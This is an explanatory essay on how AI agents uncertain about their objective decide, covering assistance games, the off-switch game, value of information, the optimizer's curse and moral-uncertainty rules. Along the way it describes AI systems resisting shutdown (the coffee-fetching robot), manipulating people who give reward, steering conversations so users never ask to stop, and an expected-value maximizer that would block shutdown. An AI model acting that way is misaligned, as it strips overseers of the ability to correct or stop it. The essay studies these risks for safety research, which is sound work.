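# Why an agent that is uncertain about its objective may still act boldly

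## What it means for an agent to be uncertain about its objective

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a thermostat, a household robot, or a program that books travel. In most of the theory of agents, a designer specifies the objective, and the agent looks for the acts most likely to achieve it. An agent that is uncertain about its objective instead holds several candidate objectives and assigns each a probability of being the right one.

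### Candidate objectives and expected value

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A digital assistant called Rob has to decide whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob does not know how much the hotel would be worth to her, and treats every value from −40 to 60 as equally likely, where 0 is the value of not booking. This uncertainty can be summarized as two candidate objectives. With probability 0.6, booking is better for Alice than not booking, by 30 on average, and with probability 0.4 it is worse, by 20 on average.

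The usual way to choose under such doubt is to weight each possible value by its probability and add up:

$$EV(a) = \sum_i p_i \, V_i(a)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of candidate objective $i$, and $V_i(a)$ is what act $a$ is worth if that objective is the right one. For booking, the sum is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−20) = 10. Not booking scores 0. An expected-value maximizer always takes the option with the highest sum, so it books the hotel, even though there is a 40% chance that Alice would rather it had not. The formula's scores for all possible acts make up the mean objective, which is the probability-weighted average of the candidate objectives.

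*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the rule of maximizing expected value to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld, and credits Daniel Bernoulli with applying it to "utility", the worth of an outcome to the person concerned, instead of money. The rule gives bad outcomes no weight beyond their probability. Suppose an act has a 0.99 probability of an outcome worth 1 and a 0.01 probability of an outcome worth −90. Its expected value is 0.09, so an expected-value maximizer would choose it over doing nothing, which is worth 0.

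Rob is uncertain about what Alice wants. It might also be uncertain about facts, such as whether the hotel room faces a building site or whether the price will drop tomorrow. Researchers have had good tools for uncertainty about facts since the 1980s, when probability theory became the standard way for AI systems to handle incomplete knowledge of the world. But even if Rob knew every fact about the room, it could still be uncertain about its objective, because it might not know whether Alice would rather keep the money. Russell finds it odd that the field took up uncertainty about facts and overlooked uncertainty about objectives. He points to medical treatment, where a system that recommends a therapy cannot know at the start what the patient, the family and the doctors each care about.

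Doubt about facts and doubt about the objective call for different evidence. A machine can look up a price, but it has to learn from people what is worth wanting. Russell counts as evidence people's commands, requests, permissions, choices and inaction, as well as the objects and institutions they have built. In practice the two kinds of doubt occur together. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) observe in *The Off-Switch Game* that a robot might know a person's wishes exactly and still choose an act that she knows to be disastrous, because it lacks a fact that she has.

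Suppose Rob instead proposes the hotel to Alice, who says yes if she would be glad of it and no if she would not, and Rob does as she says. With probability 0.6 she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise nothing happens. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, compared with 10 for booking without asking. The difference of 8 is the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do by learning something before it chooses. All of it comes from Alice being able to refuse bookings she would have regretted. For an expected-value maximizer, a question has no value if the answer could not change its choice.

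The gain from asking first shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. In a second version of the example, Rob's estimate runs from −10 to 90, so it is 90 per cent sure Alice would like the hotel. Booking outright is then worth 40 and asking first 40.5. Asking is still better, which fits a theorem the mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967. As Neth sets it out, an expected-value maximizer that is certain to revise its probabilities correctly never expects to do better by choosing without learning first, provided the learning is free. Learning is free when it changes only the agent's probabilities and leaves the options and their values the same.

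### Russell's proposal

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has made this kind of doubt central to a proposal for safe AI. He argues against what he calls the standard model, in which people fix an objective and a machine optimizes it. People can seldom write down what they want completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective has reason to defend it. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell gives the example of a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, the robot has reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

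The alternative rests on three principles, which Russell set out in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it does not initially know what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell and his colleagues turned these principles into a mathematical model called the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share an objective that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each thing the person might want and revises these probabilities as it watches her act. Because she knows it is watching, she may also act in ways that teach it what she wants.

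The change is large in the coffee robot's case. If the robot is unsure what people want, it can treat a person reaching for its off switch as evidence that the act it was about to perform is probably bad. Since its whole purpose is to do what is good for her, it does better to let her press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, proved a version of this for a simple game, assuming that the person chooses well.

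Russell argues that such a machine would tend to leave alone features of the world whose value to people it does not know, and that even one that knew nothing about human preferences would act to widen the choices open to people. He also points out that it would have no incentive to rig its own feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a numerical reward, a clever enough machine could manipulate the person who gives the reward. In an assistance game, the reward is only evidence of what that person prefers, so a machine that tampered with it would spoil its own information and come no closer to its goal.

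These arguments explain why so many people expect an uncertain machine to be careful. Russell (2019) wrote in the New York Times that "machines will always defer to humans" however intelligent they become, and that they will ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) made the same claim to a wide readership, that machines that do not know what people prefer, and so have to turn to them for direction, will stay safe.

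Russell is more guarded in his academic writing, and his proposal is stronger for it. He concedes that if the uncertainty cannot be resolved, it can be averaged away, which leaves a problem with one definite objective. He writes that his machines are different because information about preferences flows to them from people while they are running. The claim to test is therefore that the agent is uncertain, that a person's behaviour carries evidence about the right objective, and that the agent can still use that evidence when it decides. The newspaper sentence states only the first of these three parts.

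In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a player build a house in a Minecraft-like world when the assistant does not know which house the player has in mind. Its candidate objectives are the more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a person and an assistant who play such a game repeatedly, and measure how far the pair falls short of the best joint strategy in hindsight.

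### Four behaviours that pass for caution

Russell's list of asking permission, accepting correction and permitting switch-off sounds like one disposition. "Cautious" covers at least four behaviours:

- *refraining*: the agent does not perform the act;
- *choosing reversible acts*: the agent acts, but in ways that someone can later undo at acceptable cost;
- *asking first*: the agent proposes the act and waits for an answer;
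- *accepting a stop order*: the agent stops when a person tells it to.

For the rest of the argument, deferring means asking first and then abiding by the answer. None of the four behaviours guarantees any other.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiments, the successful assistant built a wall too high without asking permission. When the player broke one of the surplus blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the rest. A baseline assistant, trained with a widely used reinforcement-learning method called PPO, settled into building little or nothing, because early in training most of its blocks were in the wrong place and reduced its reward. It contributed about 0 per cent of the finished house, against 27 per cent for the successful assistant, and the simulated player did as much work with it as without it. It had only learned that moving blocks tends to lose points, though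 its inaction might have looked like prudence to someone watching.

Theorists also distinguish between not acting and asking first. The robot in the off-switch game can act directly, propose the act and wait, or switch itself off, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see it as an advantage of their design that the robot has no incentive to switch itself off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (a corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down), builds the same distinction into a scoring rule. The part of the rule that rewards deference gives an assistant +1 for waiting for the person and −1 for either bypassing her or shutting down unasked.

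An agent can also protect its options without asking for guidance throughout a project. Low-impact agents are penalized for any plan that changes the world much. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) objects that this punishes whole plans when only particular steps are dangerous. It favors an agent that starts on ambitious plans and pauses to learn more just before a step that would destroy its options. Such an agent might look reckless for most of a project because it consults only before those steps.

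An agent that always obeys stop orders can still do harm. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a chatbot that is rewarded in training for keeping a person talking, and might therefore steer the conversation so that she never asks it to stop. An agent might also make itself so indispensable that stopping it would do real harm, so a sensible overseer would leave it running. Carey and Everitt therefore set three conditions. The agent must shut down whenever the person requests it (obedience). The person must request it whenever stopping is better in expectation than continuing (vigilance), and the agent must not prevent this. Shutting the agent down must leave people no worse off than a neutral baseline (caution). Their technical sense of "caution" doesn't exactly match any of the four behaviours. They prove that if all three conditions hold, the outcome is, in expectation,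 no worse than neutral. Obedience alone doesn't guarantee this. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the standard criteria for accepting correction and still harm people on average, and that an agent can benefit people on average while failing those criteria.

### Three conditions for deference

Rob's reason for asking Alice was worth 8 units, and small changes to the story remove it.

Suppose first that her answer reaches Rob so garbled that it amounts to a coin toss. If Rob asks, it will carry out a random half of its proposals, which are worth 10 on average, so asking has an expected value of 5. Booking without asking is worth 10, so Rob books. For asking to be worthwhile, the answer must depend on what is good for the person, and the agent must be able to tell that it does. Russell gives a reason why that is hard. Whoever loses a game of chess made a mistake somewhere, and a machine that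 read every move as a faithful sign of preference would conclude that the loser had wanted to lose.

Asking is also worthwhile only if waiting does little harm. Asking takes Alice's attention and causes some delay, and the last room may go to another guest before she answers. If the combined loss is more than 8 units, Rob does better to book at once. In the version where Rob is 90 per cent sure, the threshold is only half a unit, so a confident agent may do better not to ask even when asking is only slightly inconvenient.

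The choice must still be open when Alice answers. If Rob has already made a nonrefundable payment, it can learn something about her tastes from her refusal, but the refusal won't change the booking.

Whether real systems meet these conditions is partly an empirical question. Neth cautions that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected value. Laidlaw and colleagues add that chat assistants are usually trained by rewarding single responses that people rate highly, which gives a model little reason to stay uncertain about a user's goal or to ask clarifying questions. A theorem about an ideal agent may therefore describe a deployed one badly, so it is best to consider each kind of evidence separately. Proofs and philosophical arguments establish what an agent with several candidate objectives ought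 to do by its own standards. The economics of irreversible decisions quantifies what is gained or lost by waiting, and simulations test whether the theory holds for agents that have to learn. Experiments with language-model agents, records of how people use them and incident reports show how often such systems stop to ask.

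## Proof that averaging over objectives amounts to pursuing one

Suppose an assistant manages an organization's files and is allowed to permanently delete an old archive. It is unsure which of three objectives the owner has. With probability 0.6 she mainly wants a tidy file store, and deletion is worth +10. With probability 0.3 she cares only a little about tidiness, and deletion is worth +2. With probability 0.1 she treasures the old records, and deletion is worth −40. Keeping the archive is worth 0 in every case.

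If the assistant can't find out more, its expected value for deletion is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−40) = 2.6. Since this is more than 0, it deletes the archive, despite a one in ten chance of doing her serious, irreversible harm. An assistant certain that deletion is worth 2.6 would do the same. This equivalence holds for any probabilities and values, any set of candidate objectives, and plans of any length.

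### The proof

A plan, written π, is a complete rule for what to do in each situation that may arise. Because chance plays a part, following π can lead to any of several histories. Let $P(h \mid \pi)$ be the probability of history $h$ under that plan, and let $R_i(h)$ be what the history is worth if candidate objective $i$ is the right one. Under that candidate alone, the plan is worth

$$V_i(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, R_i(h)$$

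The uncertain agent weights each of these values by the probability $p_i$ of the candidate and adds them up:

$$\sum_i p_i V_i(\pi) = \sum_i p_i \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, R_i(h) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_i p_i R_i(h) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, \bar{R}(h)$$

The first equality substitutes the definition of $V_i$. The second uses the linearity of expectation to add up the same products in a different order. The third writes the inner sum as $\bar{R}(h)$, the mean objective, which is the average worth of history $h$ across the candidates. The final expression is the score that π would get from an agent whose only goal was $\bar{R}$. Since the uncertain agent and this one give every plan the same score, they rank all plans alike.

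*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves this for Markov decision processes, the standard model of choice over time, in which the agent picks an act at each step and chance determines the next state. The proof adapts a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir and works for any probability distribution over reward functions. The value of a history is the sum of the rewards for its states, so the agent can average each state's reward over the distribution before planning. This gives an ordinary reward function, which an ordinary planner can optimize without any information about the original uncertainty.

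*Probabilities, weights, sums* (Armstrong, 2020) makes the same point about an agent that maximizes half of one reward function plus half of another. The halves could be the probabilities that each function is the right one, or the weights that show how much each one matters. If the agent will learn nothing more that bears on the question, it behaves the same way in either case. Armstrong's examples include an agent that is sure of the half-and-half mixture, and an agent that gives even odds to two other objectives, which are one and a half times the first function minus half of the second, and the reverse. The second agent thinks that one of the two functions counts negatively but does not know which, and it still acts exactly like the first agent.

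### The assumption that learning breaks

The proof requires that the agent maximize expected value and that values under rival objectives share a common scale. The second assumption is contestable. The probabilities $p_i$ must also be independent of the plan. If the agent's actions could make an easily satisfied objective more probable, it would have a reason to take them. Armstrong calls a learning process "unriggable" when the agent's expected beliefs about its reward are the same whichever policy it follows.

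The last assumption is easy to overlook because it appears only in the notation. $P(h \mid \pi)$ has no index $i$, so each history has the same probability whichever objective is right. Suppose instead that the assistant asks the owner and abides by her answer, and that she refuses exactly when she treasures the records. The history "she refuses and the archive survives" then has probability 1 under the third candidate and 0 under the other two. This probability depends on $i$, so it can't move outside the sum over $i$, and the second equality fails.

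The uncertain assistant values asking at 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.6, compared with 2.6 for deleting at once. An assistant that is certain of the mean objective also expects the owner to approve nine times in ten, but it thinks deletion is worth 2.6 whatever she says. It values asking at 0.9 × 2.6 = 2.34, so it deletes without asking. The two assistants have the same mean objective and act differently only because the uncertain one can treat her answer as evidence about its goal. Evidence about facts, such as the size of the archive, would not make them act differently as long as it was equally probable under every candidate objective.

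In "The Off-Switch Game", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who proposed uncertain agents, call this equivalence well known and say that it assumes the agent cannot learn more about its reward function. They argue that a person's decision to press the off switch violates this assumption because it gives the agent information about that function.

Real agents will often fall somewhere between learning nothing about their objective and learning it immediately. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models an agent that discovers the true reward function at some random later time. The best policy balances the reward the agent can earn before then against how well it will be able to pursue the true reward afterwards. As the expected time to discovery grows without limit, maximizing the mean reward becomes optimal. Agents also shouldn't wait for full knowledge before acting.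 *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* points out that nobody would want a household robot that had to learn how they like their walls painted before it would bake a cake.

### Why spread and unknown side effects drop out

The agent averages the values that the candidate objectives assign to an action, without accounting for how widely those values vary. For example, deleting a second archive might be worth +100, +20 or −634, with the same three probabilities as before. The mean is again 2.6, but the standard deviation rises from about 15 to about 215. An expected-value maximizer values each deletion the same as a guaranteed gain of 2.6.

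The possible harm contributes −4 to the first archive's sum. If the loss were larger than 66, the sum would be negative and the assistant would keep the archive. It would also keep the archive if the probability of the loss rose above about 15 per cent while the other two candidates kept their relative odds. A planner that penalized spread would keep the archive at a smaller loss or a lower probability of loss.

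The missing term is more serious because doubt about an objective tends to affect many acts at once. Suppose the assistant has a hundred archives like the first. If they belong to a hundred unrelated owners, about ten deletions will do serious harm, and the total will probably be near +260. If they all belong to one owner, there is a one-in-ten chance that she treasures every one of them and that the total is −4,000. In both cases, the expected total is 260 and the assistant deletes all hundred.

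Side effects whose value the agent doesn't know can drop out of the sum. Suppose deleting the archive breaks links in documents that other people wrote, and the assistant has no idea whether anybody minds. If it considers the broken links equally likely to be worth +5 or −5, they add nothing and the sum stays at 2.6, as it would if the values were +500 and −500.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which a designer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. She never thinks of lava. None of the maps she has in mind contains any, so a reward that punished lava and one that ignored it would have produced the same behavior there. A robot that knows this concludes that it can't trust what her reward function implies about lava. However, the paper's appendix warns that maximizing expected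 reward would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve", because it amounts to planning with the mean of the reward functions the robot considers possible. If the robot's guesses about lava average to zero, the route with the highest expected reward may run through it. The researchers therefore gave their robot a risk-averse rule.

Russell claims that an uncertain machine would leave unfamiliar parts of the world alone. Therefore, if the machine cannot learn, the claim holds only if its estimates of the value of unfamiliar changes average below zero. That may be reasonable, since people have arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, and an arbitrary change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. But the restraint then comes from the negative mean, and an agent with the same mean and no uncertainty would be just as restrained.

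### Uncertainty or expected information gain

If doubt affects an agent's actions only when the agent can learn, "uncertainty" may be the wrong name for what makes it careful. The researcher Michael Cohen argued this in a forum post, *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, which starts from the intuition that an agent unsure of its objective will act conservatively until it knows better. A natural measure of this uncertainty is entropy, which expresses in bits how evenly the agent's probabilities are divided among the possibilities. The archive assistant's entropy is about 1.3 bits whether or not it can reach the owner. However high its entropy, an agent that expects no observation to change its probabilities will act on the weighted mixture of its candidate objectives.

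Cohen proposes looking instead at expected information gain, roughly how far the agent expects its beliefs to move over a given number of steps. The gain is the full 1.3 bits if the owner will say exactly which of the three candidates is right, and zero if nobody can reach her.

Rohin Shah, another participant, agreed that uncertainty makes a difference only while there is something left to learn. He kept the older term because it describes what a programmer changes, which is to replace a single reward function in the code with a distribution over reward functions. In the LessWrong copy of the exchange, a commenter suspected that the agent would act conservatively only if it also had a deeper wish to discover its objective. The reply was that the agent needs no such wish. If it reasons as though it will be scored by one candidate reward function, drawn according to its probabilities, then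 finding out which one helps it score well.

Cohen also thought the information an agent gains while following its own policy dwindles quickly. Shah objected that the theorem Cohen cited describes only the limit, not the speed. Cohen conceded this but believed the total over all time was finite. The speed matters because an agent that has stopped learning is back to pursuing a single mean objective, so by then it needs to understand the right one well. Shah did not think this understanding had to be perfect, since a household robot need not find the best cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly. He worried more that the right objective might not be among the candidates, and that the designers might misjudge what people's behavior is evidence for. If both problems were solved, he would accept an agent that maximized expected value, even though it would stop people from shutting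 it down.

Expected information gain is a better guide than uncertainty, but it isn't quite the right quantity either. Let the assistant put one yes-or-no question to the owner, and let her answer truthfully:

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected value after the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you care only a little about tidiness? | 0.88 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Do you mainly want a tidy file store? | 0.97 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
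| Do you treasure the old records? | 0.47 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

A yes to the first question makes deletion worth 2, and a no raises its expected value to about 2.9. The assistant deletes the archive either way, so the question is useless to it even though the answer is informative. The last question is the least informative but the most valuable, because it is the only one that identifies exactly the case in which the assistant should hold back. The assistant's reason to ask is therefore the value of information.

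### The optimizer's curse

So far we have assumed that the agent's probabilities and values are correct. In practice it has to estimate them and will make errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so this rule favors overestimated options as well as good ones.

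Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options whose true value is 0, and estimates whose random errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chooser expects 0.85 and gets 0. With ten such options the gap grows to 1.54. It shrinks when the true values differ, because the best option is then easier to spot. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the chooser finds the best option 73 per cent of the time and overestimates its pick by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave this last figure as 0.22 because of an error in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

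The proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) takes one line. Let $c$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best, and write $e$ for estimates and $v$ for true values. Then

$$e_c - v_c \;\ge\; e_b - v_b$$

because $c$ has at least as high an estimate as $b$, and at most as high a true value. The estimate of $b$ is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero, and the left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen option, averages zero or more.

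The archive assistant has this problem if it screens thousands of archives and deletes each one whose sum is positive. It will underestimate the probability of harm for some archives, and those archives are more likely to have a positive sum. If the true probability for an archive were 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the probabilities of the other two candidates kept the same ratio, deleting it would be worth about −2.1.

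Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the error is in the forecast, since the option that looks best may still be the best choice even if it is worth less than it seems. That is right when all the estimates are equally reliable, but otherwise the choice itself can be wrong. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine may be off by as much as 20 coins, and the highest is 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so a chooser who trusts the labels takes the box labeled 60 and gets five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds.

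Smith and Winkler correct each estimate by combining it with a prior, the chooser's probability distribution for the true values before seeing the estimates. If the distributions are bell-shaped and the true values vary as much as the errors do, the corrected estimate is halfway between the raw estimate and the value of the average option. Suppose the assistant's raw estimate of the value of deleting an archive is 2.6. If deleting a typical archive is worth −4, the corrected estimate is −0.7 and the assistant keeps the archive. If deleting a typical archive is worth −1, the corrected estimate is 0.8 and the assistant deletes it.

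With a correct prior, the curse disappears, because the corrected estimate is the expected value given everything the chooser has seen, and choosing based on that same evidence adds no bias. So an agent whose probabilities already come from a correct prior, properly updated, should not mark down its best-looking option a second time. The hard part is knowing where these distributions are supposed to come from, a question Ben-Haim raises. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post worries that a bad prior would only hide old mistakes.

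Even with a perfect prior, the agent maximizes the mean. The prior only corrects the numbers that go into it. If the assistant has made every correction and still gets a mean of +2.6, it deletes the archive, and the owner loses records she treasured in one case out of ten, just as often as the assistant expected.

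## Philosophical arguments over stakes and risk among rival values

The archive assistant's decision to delete rests on the assumptions that the harm to an owner who treasures her records is −40 and that this harm should count only in proportion to its probability. Philosophers dispute both assumptions in the literature on moral uncertainty, the problem of how people should act when they don't know which moral theory is right.

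MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness in *Moral Uncertainty*. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is how good a choice it is if that theory is true. The rule is expected-value maximization with moral theories as the candidate objectives, each weighted by the person's credence (degree of belief) in it.

The simplest rival to maximizing expected value is to follow whichever theory seems most probable. *Moral Uncertainty* argues against this rule with the case of Susan, who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One of her three options is extremely wrong if it matters, another is extremely wrong if it doesn't, and the third is slightly wrong either way. The third option is a sensible hedge, but no theory she finds credible recommends it. Maximizing expected value is more cautious than following the most probable theory.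 An assistant that followed the most probable objective would delete the archive, however much the records might mean to the owner, because the objective that favors tidiness has a probability of 0.6.

The book also argues that the same rule should apply to doubt about facts and doubt about morality. Sophie is certain that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or what makes something a person in the moral sense. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to find out which kind hers was before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd. Expected value is the standard rule for doubt about facts, so the book extends it to morality. MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, remark that many people had treated the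 rule as the default without offering much positive argument for it.

### What fixes the scale

If the worst case for the archive were −70 instead of −40, the assistant's total would fall from +2.6 to −0.4 and the assistant would keep the archive, even though its probabilities and each candidate's preferred option would be unchanged. The choice between boldness and restraint depends on the size of one number, and it isn't obvious what evidence bears on it.

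Within a single theory, if option B is exactly as choiceworthy as an even chance of A or C, then B's value lies halfway between theirs. Comparisons like this fix the ratios between a theory's differences in value, but not the unit. Multiplying all of a theory's values by 100 leaves its recommendations unchanged in every situation. Some philosophers conclude that comparing units across theories is meaningless. In the archive case, an owner who certainly treasured her records would behave the same whether the assistant wrote down her loss as −40 or −4,000, provided it rescaled her other values too.

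The assistant therefore needs a unit that matters equally under every candidate objective, such as the owner's time. Suppose the evidence suggests that she would spend forty hours recovering the records if she treasured them, and ten hours tidying by hand if she mainly wanted a tidy store. If an hour matters equally to her in both cases, the figures are −40 and +10. If the evidence had pointed to seventy hours instead of forty, the assistant would refrain. *Moral Uncertainty* accepts such comparisons where two views differ on a single issue. For example, two versions of utilitarianism, the theory that one should produce as much wellbeing as possible, may agree about humans and disagree only about whether animals count.

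A common unit of value can fail even between closely related theories. Prioritarianism resembles utilitarianism but gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both hold that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving the second person looks like a common unit. Suppose a drug gives each of two people nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. For sixteen-year-olds, saving the second person is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. For sixty-four-year-olds, it equals more than sixteen. The assistant could go wrong in the same way by using an hour of the owner's time as a common unit, if an owner who treasures old records is also likely to be retired and have hours to spare.

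When an agent is unsure which theory of population ethics is right, her choice can depend heavily on how the theories' stakes are compared. Total utilitarianism values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism values the average. Total utilitarianism decides almost every real choice about population if the two theories are set to agree on the stakes in a world with one inhabitant, but average utilitarianism does if they are set to agree in a world with 10<sup>100</sup> inhabitants. The book cites a calculation by the philosopher Brian Hedden that equates a unit of total wellbeing with a unit of average wellbeing. On that scale, an agent should raise the population from 6 to 24 billion while halving average happiness, unless she is more than 99.9999999916 per cent sure of the average view.

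An assistant that is unsure of the scale might average over possible scales, but the answer depends on which figure it holds fixed. Suppose it thinks losing treasured records is equally likely to matter four times or ten times as much as gaining a tidy store. If it fixes the tidy store at +10, the loss is −40 or −100, which averages −70, so it keeps the archive. If it fixes the loss at −40, the tidy store is worth +10 or +4, which averages +7, and the weaker liking for tidiness is worth +2 or +0.8, which averages +1.4. The total for deleting the archive is then +0.62, so it deletes it.

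### What normalizing does to the stakes

One can rescale theories that share no unit so that each has equal influence for a given credence. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as the same size under every theory. *Moral Uncertainty* objects that this gives too much power to theories that sort all acts into permitted and forbidden. Suppose someone has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing ten billion people into lives of agony to saving ten billion lives, and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. On Lockhart's scale, a single lie counts as much as the ten billion lives of agony, so she may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. The book instead equalizes the variance, which measures how widely a theory's values spread around their average.

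Either method removes the stakes from the archive example. With only two options, each candidate has one difference in value, and rescaling makes all those differences equal in size. Deleting scores 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8, whether the worst case was −40, −70 or −7 million. Only the candidates' probabilities affect the result, and deletion is better under candidates with a combined probability of 0.9 and worse under one with a probability of 0.1.

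The verdict can also depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the assistant could scatter a thousand copies of the archive across the file store, which is worth −1,000 under both candidates that like tidiness and 0 under the one that values the records. The tidy candidates' values now cover such a wide range that, after rescaling, the gap between deleting and keeping almost vanishes for them. The rescaled total therefore favors keeping the archive, under both Lockhart's method and equal variance. *Moral Uncertainty* concedes that adding or removing an option can have this effect, but leaves open how serious the objection is. Measuring each theory's spread over all conceivable options would avoid the problem, but nobody could do it in practice.

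The book reserves normalization for theories that have no common unit. According to the book, if a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, one should represent the theory that way. An assistant with evidence of what its owner stands to lose should therefore not use a normalization that discards that evidence.

### Fanaticism

Keeping the stakes creates the opposite problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. A very improbable theory can determine the choice if its stakes are large enough. In *Moral Uncertainty*, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which favors lying, and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. One per cent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires him to let the ten people die.

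Finite stakes can have the same effect. Suppose the assistant that keeps the archive because the worst case is −70 also considers a new candidate, with a probability of one in a million, under which the owner finds clutter so unbearable that deletion is worth +100 million. This adds 100 to the total, so the assistant deletes the archive. If deletion were worth −100 million under the new candidate, the assistant would keep the archive even if deletion were worth +10 under all the others. Fanaticism can therefore make an agent reckless or stop it from acting at all, depending on which extreme candidate someone happened to include.

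The rule of maximizing expected value breaks down when both options have infinite stakes. Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, and then both options have an expected value of minus infinity. He should also allow some chance that each option is infinitely right. Once an option has some probability of being infinitely wrong and some of being infinitely right, its expected value is undefined. This applies to practically every choice he makes. The rule gives an agent in this position no reason to do nothing out of caution, because doing nothing has an undefined expected value too.

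One reply is to give absolutism a credence of zero, but that means being certain that no evidence could change one's mind. The main reply in *Moral Uncertainty* is that doubt about facts raises the same difficulty, since nobody can rule out an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. Whatever solves the problem there should solve it for morality. This reply defends the study of moral uncertainty, but it doesn't tell someone with a little credence in absolutism what to do, and the book says that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution.

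The book also suggests a different scale, on which the two theories agree about how bad a lie is rather than how good it is to save a life. Doug should then lie if his credence in this way of comparing them is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. But the suggestion works only because it raises the value of saving lives to the same infinite level as the wrong of lying, so a scale that Doug thinks improbable can determine what he should do.

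Another standard reply is to bound value, so that nothing counts as better than an upper limit or worse than a lower one. *Moral Uncertainty* warns that this makes the right action depend oddly on facts about the past, and that the advice becomes bizarre near the limits. An agent that believes things are already almost as bad as possible would see little harm in making them worse. Bounds can also make an agent bolder. If no loss can exceed 50, the assistant counts the −70 as −50, which raises the total to +1.6, so the assistant deletes the archive.

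Some philosophers propose ignoring extremely small probabilities. This rules out the one-in-a-million candidates, but the result depends on what counts as a single possibility. Suppose the assistant ignores anything below one in a thousand, and splits the candidate that treasures the records into a thousand versions according to which record she loves most. Each version has a probability of one in ten thousand, so the assistant ignores them all and sees no reason to keep the archive. Following the most probable theory has a similar flaw. If someone with 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism learns that it comes in two versions and gives each 30 per cent, a rival at 40 per cent becomes the most probable theory. Small risks also add up. An agent that takes a million independent one-in-a-million risks has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

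### Risk aversion about value itself

Maximizing expected value can seem reckless even without far-fetched candidates. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* describes a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response has an even chance of saving everyone or no one, and the other is certain to save 400. The gamble saves 500 on average, but many people would choose the certain 400. Since the last life saved is worth as much as the first, they are risk-averse about value itself.

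Zhao grants that moderate risk aversion may be permissible but argues that people should nearly always act as if they had none. He starts with long series of choices. Over 100 independent choices like this one, always gambling saves more people than always playing safe about 97.2 per cent of the time. The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of gambles, while the typical deviation from it grows only with the square root of that number. Zhao adapts a theorem by Stephen Ross, which implies that almost any risk-averse agent will accept a long enough series of independent, favorable gambles. The exceptions are extreme, such as an agent who would rather lose $50 for certain than face a one-in-10<sup>30</sup> chance of losing $100.

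Zhao argues that someone who plays safe each time ends up with a series of choices she would have rejected as a whole, so she should adopt the plan she prefers for the whole series and stick to it in every choice. He admits that this gives no reason for boldness to a person near the end of life with few choices left, or to anyone facing a decision with far higher stakes than all their others.

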